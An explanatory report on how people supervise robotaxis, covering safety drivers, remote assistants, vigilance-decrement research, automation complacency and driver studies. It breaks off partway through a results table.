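# Human supervision of robotaxis: can operators stay attentive, and how could regulators enforce it?

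## Who supervises a robotaxi, and what must each of them notice?

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers while software steers, brakes and accelerates. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and the carmaker Tesla run the best-known services in the United States. Customers hail the cars through an app, and many of the cars travel with nobody in the driver's seat. People still supervise them from the front seats, from a second car behind, or from an office that may be on another continent. These supervisors must notice quite different things depending on their job.

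### The driving task and its fallback

*Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles' rulebook for self-driving cars, defines the "dynamic driving task" as everything a driver does in real time: steering, speeding up and slowing down, planning manoeuvres, signalling, and spotting, recognising and responding to objects and events. It excludes choosing the destination. By this definition, watching the road is part of driving, even when a supervisor's hands are idle.

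The fallback is needed when the system develops a fault or the car leaves the conditions it was designed for, such as certain roads, weather or hours. Either a human then takes over the driving, or the human or the software brings the car to a *minimal risk condition*. California defines this as a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. For example, a car has reached this condition if it pulls over because it has lost contact with the company's staff.

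The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and two of them matter most for ride-hailing. At Level 2 the software steers and controls speed, but a human must supervise all the time and is the fallback. At Level 4 the software does the whole driving task within its set conditions and carries out its own fallback. (Level 3 lies between: the software drives, and a human must take over on request.)

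Tesla's ride-hailing service in the San Francisco Bay Area is Level 2. According to Electrek's *Tesla Robotaxi ‘safety driver’ caught sleeping on video*, an employee in the driver's seat is responsible for the car at all times, just like a private owner using Tesla's driver-assistance package, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Waymo's cars, which carry passengers with no staff on board, are Level 4. A level describes who must catch a failure, and a company can change it by moving the supervisor. In Austin, Tesla put its supervisor in the front passenger seat instead, which made the service count as a higher level of automation for federal crash reporting, according to the car site ArenaEV.

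### The people who supervise

The roles differ in what the person sees and controls, and most of all in how much time they have to act. A car at 30 mph covers about 13 metres a second. If the software fails to react to something 40 metres ahead, the supervisor has about three seconds to notice the error, decide that the car is not going to brake, and act. Part of that time is spent waiting to see whether the software will react, because a supervisor who intervened at every hazard would in effect be driving the car.

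A *safety driver* has a full set of controls during those three seconds. California requires its test drivers to sit in the driver's seat, hold the right class of licence, monitor both the road and the system, and be able to perform the fallback "immediately". An ordinary ride-hailing driver who switches on Level 2 assistance in his own car has the same view, controls and three seconds.

A *safety monitor* sees nearly the same road from the passenger seat but can only stop the car. Electrek describes Tesla's Austin monitors as keeping a finger on a kill switch throughout the ride. Stopping deals with many dangers, but not with a lorry closing from behind, and it doesn't help once a car is stuck. UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control*, which relays Electrek's reading of federal crash data, describes a July 2025 case in which the employee on board could not get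 the car to continue. A remote operator then took control and drove it over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph.

The *chase-car observer* is worse placed to intervene. Hurd (2026) reported in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’* that cars carrying monitors were following robotaxis with no staff inside, but described no way for the monitors to stop the robotaxis. An observer who cannot stop the robotaxi can report a mistake or help afterward, but cannot prevent it.

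A *remote driver* steers, brakes and accelerates from elsewhere, using camera images that arrive a fraction of a second late. Tesla told Senator Edward Markey, who questioned seven companies in February 2026, that its remote staff may drive a car at up to 10 mph. In the letter, quoted in Futurism's *Assuming Control*, Tesla calls this "the final escalation maneuver" for rare cases. The delay is a good reason for a low limit. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a lag of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car covers 4 metres at 30 mph and 1.3 metres at 10 mph. Low speed has not prevented every collision. UA.News lists five in Tesla's reports that followed a remote takeover, and the speeds it gives range from 0.4 to 9 mph, though it does not give one for every collision. Tesla does not disclose how often its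 remote staff intervene, so a collision rate cannot be calculated.

A *remote assistant* supplies information or advice while the software drives. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the assistant sees live pictures from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional rendering of what the car perceives, and can rewind to see how the scene developed. If the cones at a construction site are oddly arranged, the car may send a question about which lane they close. The assistant can answer it, name a lane to use or, in the hardest cases, propose a path, and the software evaluates the reply before acting. Waymo mentions no deadline for the reply. While waiting, the software keeps reassessing the scene and may resolve the problem alone or stop.

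| Role | Sees | Controls | Time to act | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | The road, directly | Everything | Seconds, often without warning | The software's error runs its course |
| Safety monitor | The road, from the passenger seat | A stop control | The same seconds | The same |
| Chase-car observer | The robotaxi from outside | Nothing that Hurd describes | The same seconds, too few to be of use without a stop control | The robotaxi drives on |
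| Remote driver | Camera images, slightly delayed | Steering, brakes, accelerator; at Tesla up to 10 mph | Seconds once the car moves, less the delay | A stuck car stays stuck |
| Remote assistant | Live and recorded camera views, a 3D rendering | Answers, a lane or a path, which the software may reject | No stated limit | The car waits, stops or solves the problem itself |
| Ride-hailing driver using Level 2 in his own car | The road, directly | Everything | Seconds, often without warning | The error runs its course |

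### Watching and answering

These roles involve two jobs: watching continuously for failures that trigger no alert, and answering requests from the car about scenes the person was not watching.

Safety drivers, monitors, chase-car observers and Level 2 ride-hailing drivers all watch for mistakes by the software. For most of a shift they should do nothing, and the ride goes the same whether they are attentive or daydreaming until the software makes a mistake. Some failures come with a warning. Hurd explains that certain errors in Tesla's software used to trigger an immediate hand-off to the driver, but recent versions attempt to recover on their own. Drivers are interrupted less often as a result, but fewer failures come with an alarm, and drivers must still notice the silent ones themselves.

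An alert directs a remote assistant to one car and one question, so the assistant doesn't have to stay attentive through a long wait, but must work out what happened in the minute before the alert. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that its assistants do not continuously monitor any vehicle and respond only to specific requests. It therefore rejects a popular comparison with airline dispatchers, who follow a flight for its whole duration. Changing Lanes, a newsletter, prefers a comparison with air traffic controllers, but they also track their aircraft throughout. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 cars, too few to watch every car.

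A request can be small. Waymo's cars treat a traffic light that has gone dark as a four-way stop but occasionally request confirmation from a person, according to a company blog post quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS). However, a car sends a request only if its software detects something it can't handle. If the software misjudges a scene with full confidence, it sends no request, and if the car has no staff on board, nobody is watching to catch the mistake. Such a service relies on the software to detect its own failures, because the remote staff don't take over the job of watching.

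Job titles don't reliably show which of the two jobs a person is doing. California's definition of a remote assistant covers someone who advises a car in a situation it cannot manage. It also covers someone who alerts the system that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition, which requires noticing the trouble before the software does. A company could therefore employ "remote assistants" who watch cars all day.

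Whether assistants merely advise is also disputed. Koopman, a critic who writes on the safety of automated vehicles, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a person who tells the car the colour of a traffic light is completing part of the driving task. The wording of California's rules gives him some support, because it lists recognising and classifying objects as a driving subtask and defines a remote driver as anyone outside the driver's seat who performs "part or all" of the task in real time. Waymo replies that its software can reject any suggestion, and all seven companies gave Markey's office a similar assurance. But federal investigators found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, so a wrong answer can decide what the car does. Nobody outside the companies can tell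 how often that happens, because none of them gave Markey's office a figure for how often assistants step in.

Koopman goes further in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, where he calls the industry's account a way to dodge accountability for removing safety drivers too early. The public record does not settle whether that is the motive. For attention, whether the assistant's work counts as driving matters less than whether someone prompts it. An assistant who names the colour of a light has been asked to, while a safety driver must notice a red light without being asked.

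### Who does which job in December 2026

Tesla runs two different services under one name. Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* reports that every car in the Bay Area still has a safety driver, so California treats the service as a chauffeured ride service, like a limousine company. Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* attributes the safety drivers to Tesla's reluctance to give its data to the state's DMV.

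Tesla has been removing safety monitors from its Austin robotaxis in stages. The service opened in June 2025 with monitors in the front passenger seat. On 22 January 2026 Tesla began offering rides without them, at first in only "a few" vehicles, according to a post by its head of AI quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). The chase cars came to light the same week. Seven months later the Austin fleet appeared to be running entirely without monitors on board, according to Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) and IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026). The evidence was data from Robotaxi Tracker, an independent website, so it is suggestive at best.

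In September Tesla added the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals for a safety driver to use. In July the company had claimed 380,000 miles without supervision (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By 18 October the figure was 3.1 million, about two thirds of it in Austin and the rest in Dallas, Houston and three cities in Florida. Tesla expanded to San Antonio on 9 November, and Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) puts the number of Tesla's autonomous vehicles registered in Texas at more than 1,500 that month, up from 42 in May.

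Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* reports that, under Tesla's method, the October figure for "unsupervised" driving covers miles with no safety employee on board. That definition does not rule out a chase car or remote staff, and Tesla's crash count for those miles includes collisions in which a remote operator was assisting the car or had taken control.

Waymo operates on a larger scale and with fewer kinds of supervisor. Its cars had covered more than 271 million miles by June 2026, against 3.3 million for Tesla's robotaxis in October, according to Infobae's *Cybercab vs. Waymo, el robotaxi de Elon Musk frena a tiempo* (2026). Half of its remote assistants work overseas; the company's chief safety officer told a Senate hearing in February that some were in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous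 vehicles* (2026). A separate Event Response Team, based only in the United States, deals with emergency services and the aftermath of collisions. Roadside crews retrieve cars that cannot resume driving by themselves. Waymo says it does not use remote drivers, but it told Markey of one exception, a tool that lets a trained employee move a blocked car forward at up to 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. It said staff had used the tool only in training.

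Newer entrants still begin with a person at the wheel. Avride was testing in Austin with safety drivers in October. Uber, the carmaker Lucid and the software company Nuro began testing with safety drivers in the Bay Area in December 2025 and moved to driverless tests in November 2026, according to Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*. They plan to open the service to the public in early 2027.

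The evidence on Chinese operators is thin. The usual Chinese word for a supervising employee, *anquanyuan* or "safety officer", does not specify where the person sits; IT之家 uses it for Tesla's in-car monitors. The newsletter Changing Lanes claims that Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide use actual teleoperation, which would make their remote staff remote drivers in California's sense. It is unclear from this claim whether those staff follow each trip throughout or take over only when a car is stuck.

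The largest group of potential supervisors is subscribers to Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), who work for none of these companies. MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026) reports 1.74 million active subscriptions in October, 67% more than a year earlier, but the total does not show how many subscribers carry paying passengers. Tesla says the driver must actively monitor the system and that it does not make the car autonomous, according to UA.News' *Tesla net profit falls 43% in Q3 2026*. Anyone who drives for a ride-hailing app with the system switched on is therefore doing a safety driver's job. Tesla now promises unsupervised driving in customers' cars for the second quarter of 2027, but only in districts that its robotaxi network serves.

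## Why does attention fade when the automation rarely fails?

Safety drivers spend most of a shift watching for errors that don't happen. Psychologists have studied this kind of monitoring since the Second World War, when British radar operators were missing German submarines that their equipment had picked up. According to the 2025 review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth in 1943 to find out why.

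### The clock test

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a pointer that moved round a dial in equal steps. At irregular intervals the pointer jumped double the usual distance, and the observer had to report the jump. Nothing else happened for two hours. *The neuroelectrophysiological and behavioral effects of transcranial direct current stimulation* describes a modern computer version, in which a dot moves every two seconds and makes 32 double jumps in about 33 minutes, or roughly one in every thirty steps.

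Mackworth's observers became about 10% less accurate at detecting signals in the first half-hour, and their accuracy then fell more slowly until the end of the watch. Psychologists use the term *vigilance decrement* when people detect fewer rare signals, or respond to them more slowly, as time on watch grows. Even highly motivated people made mistakes on the clock test, according to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*, so laziness does not explain the decline. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review 75 years of this research and report that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate Mackworth's decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so an employer who merely reminds safety drivers to stay alert is relying on a method that failed.

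Still, a 10% loss is modest. From the clock test alone, we would expect a safety driver to be slightly less effective at the end of a shift than at the start, but still useful.

### Failing to see and failing to act

A driver who does not brake may not have noticed the problem, or may have noticed something odd and decided to wait. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) argue in *Beyond detection rate* that the count of missed signals cannot distinguish these cases. They recommend signal detection theory, which separately measures how well a person can tell a signal from its absence (*sensitivity*) and how much evidence the person requires before responding (the *criterion*).

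Take a safety driver who is judging whether the software is about to make a mistake. Normal driving sometimes looks alarming and real errors sometimes look harmless, so the evidence overlaps. Let H be the proportion of real errors at which the driver intervenes, and F the proportion of normal moments at which the driver intervenes needlessly. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If the evidence from both kinds of moment follows bell curves of equal width, then:

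Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A larger d′ means the driver tells errors from normal driving more reliably. A larger c means the driver needs stronger evidence before acting. The invented figures below show how either a smaller d′ or a larger c can reduce detections from 85% to 70%.

| | Errors caught (H) | Needless interventions (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
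| Start of the shift | 85% | 5% | 2.68 | 0.30 |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 70% | 1.6% | 2.68 | 0.82 |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 70% | 13% | 1.66 | 0.30 |

Only the rate of needless interventions can distinguish a driver who has become more reluctant to act from one who has become worse at telling errors from normal driving. The rate falls in the first case and rises in the second. The question has been hard to settle because people in vigilance experiments make so few false alarms that the rate has no room to fall. As Skinner and Giesbrecht point out, greater reluctance to respond (a stricter criterion) then looks exactly like a reduced ability to detect errors (a loss of sensitivity).

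Klein and Feltmate trace this disagreement to 1963, when one pair of researchers attributed the decrement to the criterion and another pair, using a different clock task, attributed it to sensitivity. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority, with an average effect size of 0.71. Thomson and colleagues replied in 2016 that much of this loss could be an artefact of the lack of false alarms. They asked people to pick out names of four-legged animals from a stream of words, and for one group they included names of other creatures as lures to provoke false alarms. When they compared responses to the targets with responses to the lures alone, they found that people had become more cautious over time but no less sensitive.

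A third possibility is that the person is not attending at all for part of the watch. McCarley and Yamani varied the strength of the signals and found evidence of lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more of these lapses. Other researchers applied the same method to a large existing data set and found that lapses better described the apparent loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate conclude that sensitivity losses are sometimes artefacts but that there are no grounds to dismiss them altogether, which seems right given how much the results vary with the task.

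The three failures have the same result for a passenger but need different remedies. A driver with a stricter criterion for intervening is watching the road but spends too much of the three seconds hoping the software will react. Better instructions on when to intervene might help that driver, but they wouldn't help one who is thinking about something else.

### Why attention drifts

The dominant explanation is "resource depletion". As *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* summarises it, watching is hard mental work that drains a limited pool of attention because people cannot keep refilling it. According to underload theories, attention fades instead because watching gives people so little to do that they slip into a mindless routine or start thinking about other things.

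Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed a third account, "resource control". According to *Reconceptualizing mind wandering from a switching perspective*, they regard mind-wandering as the mind's default state. Keeping attention on a task takes executive control (the capacity to direct one's thoughts towards a goal), and people apply less of it as their motivation and effort decline. On this view, attention increasingly shifts to daydreams rather than running out.

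Some evidence favours depletion. If watching uses up a resource, people's attention should fade faster when they have more to process. In See and colleagues' analysis, the loss of sensitivity grew steeply with the rate of events in two of the four kinds of task, but shrank slightly in the other two. Depletion does not easily explain the effect of Mackworth's telephone call, because a short conversation should not restore the resource. The effect is easier to explain if the call interrupted mind-wandering.

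*Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks* describes the typical finding that people make more errors as a session goes on and, when periodically asked what they are thinking about, more often report unrelated thoughts. This fits both rivals of the depletion account, but a depleted observer might also start to daydream. The 2022 study of executive control tested a more specific prediction of the resource-control account, that executive control should weaken alongside vigilance, and found that the two declined together. This supports the account, though not decisively, since depletion could also explain the result if vigilance and executive control draw on the same limited resource.

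Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single theory will prevail. They think several processes operate at once, to different degrees in different jobs. Supervising a competent car seems closer to underload than overload, because the driver has little to respond to.

### When the signal is rare

The theories so far concern time on watch, but rarity also causes misses, even when people have to give an answer about every image. Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target and varied how often one was present. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. This *low-prevalence effect* is large compared with the decline on Mackworth's clock. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that researchers have found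 it in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers looking for road hazards.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People searching for rare targets were much readier to answer "nothing there" than people searching for common ones. Their criterion for reporting a target was about 1.8 standard deviations stricter, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell a target from clutter, did not reliably differ. The true shift in criterion is probably somewhat smaller, because the small studies reported the largest effects, which often means that unimpressive results went unpublished.

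The shift was also larger when experimenters told people after each answer whether it was right. Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory experiments may therefore overstate the effect for jobs in which workers get little immediate feedback. In one road-hazard experiment they cite, the effect appeared only with feedback. But safety drivers do get a sort of feedback, because each time they leave a doubtful situation to the software and the car handles it, they learn that not intervening was correct. Experiments with feedback may therefore be the better model of their job, even if they are a worse model of radiology.

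A recent experiment suggests that mind-wandering may partly explain the apparently stricter criterion. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T was present in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked people whether they had been thinking about the search. In most of the analyses, mind-wandering accounted for most of the extra misses in the low-prevalence group. This is compatible with the finding of a stricter criterion, because people who answer "absent" without really looking will produce few detections and few false alarms, which a statistician will record as caution. However, the experiment relied on people's own reports in an online task and gave no feedback on accuracy, so the result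 needs repeating under conditions closer to work.

The effect of rarity on detection is hard to counteract. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods, including pairing up searchers and forcing people to answer more slowly. Only one raised detection, and it also raised false alarms. It mixed short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, into the long stretches of rare ones.

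The low-prevalence effect may also apply to remote assistants, even though they respond to requests rather than monitor continuously. If a car asks an assistant to confirm its reading of a scene, and its readings are nearly always right, then a mistake is a rare target. The request draws the assistant's attention to the scene, but the assistant still expects the answer to be yes.

### When a machine is doing the job

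Unlike Mackworth's observers, a safety driver has a machine to rely on, and it works nearly all the time. *Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants, usually after long experience of it working. Checking a reliable system less often than an unreliable one is sensible and is not by itself complacency.

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave 24 adults three jobs in a simulated cockpit. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while a computer watched four gauges and corrected malfunctions. They knew the computer was imperfect and had to catch the malfunctions it missed. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. For one group, the computer's reliability stayed constant, at 87.5% for half the group and about 56% for the other half. For a second group, it switched between those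 two levels every ten minutes.

The group with changing reliability soon caught more than 80% of the problems the computer missed. The group with constant reliability caught far fewer throughout. Whether the constant level was high or low made no significant difference, so steady reliability dulled people's attention at either level. Near the end, the experimenters switched the automation off altogether, but the constant group still did worse than the other. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gives a fuller account, reporting two experiments with 40 people in which the gap opened after about 20 minutes.

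The 1993 paper also found that when watching the gauges was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. People who cite the paper against safety drivers tend to leave this out. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the later studies and likewise concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, tested the harder case in which the automation fails only once. Among people doing all three cockpit tasks, more caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten. The same decline appeared in people doing a simple vigilance task. But people who only monitored the complex cockpit display caught the failure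 equally well early and late.

This is encouraging for a safety driver whose only job is to watch a busy street, at least for half an hour, but less so for anyone with a second task. A ride-hailing driver using Level 2 assistance also has to check an app, find the pickup and perhaps talk to a passenger. A bored safety driver can also add a second task by taking out a phone.

In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation*. They ranked systems by degree of automation, meaning how much of the work of gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out the machine does. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but when the automation failed, people with more of it coped worse and knew less about what was going on. These problems were most likely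 to appear once a system went beyond interpreting information and began to choose actions, and software that drives a car both chooses actions and carries them out.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983) anticipated much of this in *Ironies of Automation*, which discusses chemical plants and aircraft. She argues that designers automate because they consider humans unreliable, then leave humans the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. One of these tasks is monitoring the automation, which she calls "humanly impossible". She cites Mackworth for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

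That claim is stronger than the evidence. The detection rate of Mackworth's observers fell by about a tenth in half an hour, but they went on detecting signals for the rest of the watch, and Molloy and Parasuraman's single-task group did not decline at all. But the rest of her argument does not depend on a half-hour limit. She points out that companies install the automation because it performs better than the operator, and then ask the operator to judge whether it is performing well. An alarm can take over the watch, but then somebody must notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

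Taking over is a separate difficulty. Manual skill decays without use, so an expert operator who has spent months monitoring may respond like a beginner, just when something has gone wrong and the task is harder than usual. The operator also needs time to understand what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge describes plant operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process, whereas a daydreaming safety driver has about three seconds.

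Bainbridge argues that the response to failures that develop within seconds and without warning must be automatic. If engineers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says nobody should build the process. She also wants automatic systems to "fail obviously", because a controller that quietly compensates for a growing fault hides it until the fault is out of control. Tesla has moved in the opposite direction, away from immediate hand-offs.

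Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the largest investment in operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in and so get little practice.

### How far the laboratory findings carry over

Few jobs resemble the laboratory task of watching a dot go round in a circle. Klein and Feltmate acknowledge a "degree of unreality" in much of the research and describe how the pursuit of better measurements has made it worse. To get enough false alarms for their formulas, experimenters use signals that are hard to tell apart from other events, or make people rate their confidence after every event, which no safety driver does. *Examining the Role of Task Requirements* notes that the size of the decrement also depends on the task, and it can be small. In their own experiment, Klein and Feltmate saw sensitivity fall from 0.905 to 0.886 on a scale where 1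 is perfect.

The problem occurs in real workplaces. *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* lists studies that found attention declined over time in air traffic control, nuclear power plants, security camera monitoring and baggage screening. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. These miss rates are weaker evidence than they look, because a small tumour or a well-hidden weapon is hard to see even for someone who expects it.

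Safety drivers should find it easier to stay attentive than people watching a dial in an experiment, because a moving street is more interesting and a driver who misses an error may get hurt. But the experiments last an hour or two, while a safety driver may go for months without seeing a serious error. The classic decrement curves that Klein and Feltmate reproduce come from tasks with about 30 signals an hour, so participants had no chance to learn that signals almost never come. Studies of people in partly automated cars test this more directly than laboratory tasks do.

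### What better software does to the total risk

If people catch fewer errors as errors become rarer, improving the software has two opposite effects. A simple formula relates them:

unhandled errors per mile = software errors per mile × chance that the human misses one

Suppose every error needs a human response, all errors are equally serious, and a safety driver covers 120 miles a shift. The miss rates in this table are illustrative assumptions. No experiment has measured them for robotaxis.

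| Software error every | Shifts between errors | Human misses | Errors per 100,000 miles | Caught | Unhandled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 miles | 17 | 10% | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| 6,000 miles | 50 | 50% | 16.7 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 20,000 miles | 167 | 50% | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Between the top and bottom rows, the software becomes ten times better and the driver five times worse, so unhandled errors halve. Passengers are safer even though the driver is a much weaker safeguard. The driver prevents 45 errors per 100,000 miles from going unhandled in the top row but only 2.5 in the bottom row, so the company gets far less safety for the same wage.

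The middle row shows how better software can lead to more unhandled errors. The software there makes a third as many errors as in the top row, but if this reliability makes the driver inattentive enough to miss half of them, unhandled errors rise from 5 to 8.3 per 100,000 miles. Total risk falls only if the software's error rate drops by a larger factor than the driver's miss rate grows. The danger is greatest when the software is reliable enough for drivers to trust but still makes mistakes fairly often. If the driver initially misses 10% of errors, a tenfold improvement in the software can never increase the total, because even a driver who misses every error lets through only 5 per 100,000 miles.

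The formula omits at least one important factor, which is how hard the remaining errors are to spot. Engineers tend to fix the common, conspicuous errors first, so those that remain may be stranger and harder for a person to recognise in time. The miss rate could then rise even if the driver's attention did not fade.

At one error per 2,000 miles, a driver who works five shifts a week sees an error every three to four weeks. The driver would need about 500 shifts, or two years, to see as many errors as the classic laboratory tasks present in an hour. At one error per 20,000 miles, the gap between errors is about eight months. At that rate, if errors occur at random, a driver who works 230 shifts a year has roughly a one in four chance of seeing none in that year, and the driver's record would then not show whether they had been paying attention.

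## Do people supervising a self-driving car keep watching the road?

Drivers of partly automated cars look away from the road more than they do when driving manually, and they become less engaged as they get used to the car. Most of this evidence comes from private motorists on motorways, so it applies well to a ride-hailing driver who switches on Level 2 assistance in his own car, but less well to a trained safety driver in city traffic. Watching the road is also not always enough, because some drivers in these studies saw an obstacle approaching and waited for the car to deal with it.

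### Longer glances away

Researchers film drivers' faces and code each glance as on or off the road. They worry most about glances away that last more than two seconds, because earlier studies linked these to a higher risk of crashing, as Victor, Tivesten and colleagues note in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). A car at 70 mph covers about 63 metres in two seconds.

*How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (2022) summarises a study by Morando and colleagues of drivers' glances on real highways around the moments when Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, was switched off. Glances away from the road tended to be longer with Autopilot than in manual driving, especially glances down and towards the centre console. The mean glance was only 0.3 seconds longer, but the share of glances over two seconds, which matter most for safety, was 425% higher. These figures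 cover the period around a disengagement, when drivers about to take the wheel may behave differently than they do during a long stretch on Autopilot.

Other studies had mostly similar results. The same 2022 paper cites a naturalistic study in Virginia in which drivers spent less time looking at anything related to driving when a Level 2 system was on, and work by Gaspar and Carney that found individual glances away lasted longer. But it also cites a study that found no significant difference in the average length of glances away when cruise control and lane centring were both active.

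Automation also affects where people look when they do watch the road. According to *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, drivers using hands-off Level 2 systems spread their gaze more widely, look less at the centre of the road and glance less often at the areas that matter for safety. Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024) point out in *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving* that gaze records don't show what a person took in. In their simulator study, they used an eye-tracker to measure where drivers looked and a surprise memory test about roadside billboards to measure what they took in.

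If a car reliably keeps its lane, its driver can check a map with less risk than in manual driving, so looking away for longer is not always careless. But the driver can't catch the system's mistakes while looking at the centre console.

### After a month with the car

People might stay attentive while a system is new to them and relax later. To test this in *Disengagement From Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues lent 20 volunteers either a Range Rover Evoque or a Volvo S90 for four weeks. Both cars had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. The Volvo also had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that keeps the car centred in its lane. They counted how often drivers took their hands off the wheel, used a phone or operated the car's own electronics.

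At first, drivers showed these signs of disengagement about equally often with and without automation, according to *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the American research body that ran the trial. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show them when using Pilot Assist as they had been at the start. Cruise control alone had a smaller effect.

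Reagan also said that drivers who had got used to the lane centring were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually (quoted in *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement*, The Truth About Cars, 2020). This is less alarming than it sounds, because people driving manually rarely take both hands off the wheel. Hand position is also an imperfect guide to attention, since a driver with folded arms may be watching the road closely and one with both hands on the wheel may be daydreaming.

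Only some of the 20 volunteers drove the Volvo, so the exact ratios are uncertain. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) examined the question again with more people. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes 29 volunteers who each spent four weeks with a 2017 Volvo S90, and concludes that not all drivers pay the close attention that partial automation requires. Although the publication is recent, the car is nine years old in 2026. The results may not carry over to systems that also handle junctions and city streets, where drivers have more to watch but the car also has more to get right.

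A single simulator session would miss a change that takes weeks to appear. But a month is also short, and it is unclear whether disengagement levels off or keeps growing. In a longer study, the AAA Foundation (2023) filmed 30 people commuting in five Level 2 models, but only for six to eight weeks.

### Watching the road and still hitting the obstacle

A driver can look at the road and still be inattentive. Victor and colleagues tested whether making drivers look ahead would keep them attentive, in three experiments with 106 Volvo employees on a track near Gothenburg. Each participant sat at the wheel of a 2016 Volvo XC90 while special software drove it behind another car along a rural road at up to 70 km/h. There was no other traffic, and the software drove almost perfectly.

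After 30 minutes, the car in front suddenly swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, when the participant's car was about three seconds away from it. Participants could also have spotted the obstacle on a bend, more than ten seconds before reaching it, but the car in front then hid it again.

In the first experiment, 30 people received brief instructions to supervise the car and no reminders to pay attention. All of them looked away for more than two seconds at some point, and 11 did so for more than eight. The longest glance away lasted 39.6 seconds, and one person was asleep when an obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself, so the experiment did not show how many people would have crashed.

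In the other two experiments, the car neither braked nor gave a warning. The researchers prepared the 76 drivers in these experiments much more thoroughly. Sixteen read a two-page manual about the car's limits and their duty to supervise it. The other 60 had half an hour of training, with videos, which explained that the system does not detect objects in the road and that they would have to brake or steer themselves. All 76 received reminders if they looked away for too long, and 30 were also reminded to keep their hands on the wheel.

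The reminders made people look ahead more. Nobody in the second experiment looked away for longer than eight seconds. Yet 21 of the 76 drivers, or 28%, hit the obstacle.

| Preparation | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers | Hit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes on the road | Bag | 16 | 5 |
| Training | Eyes on the road | Bag | 15 | 4 |
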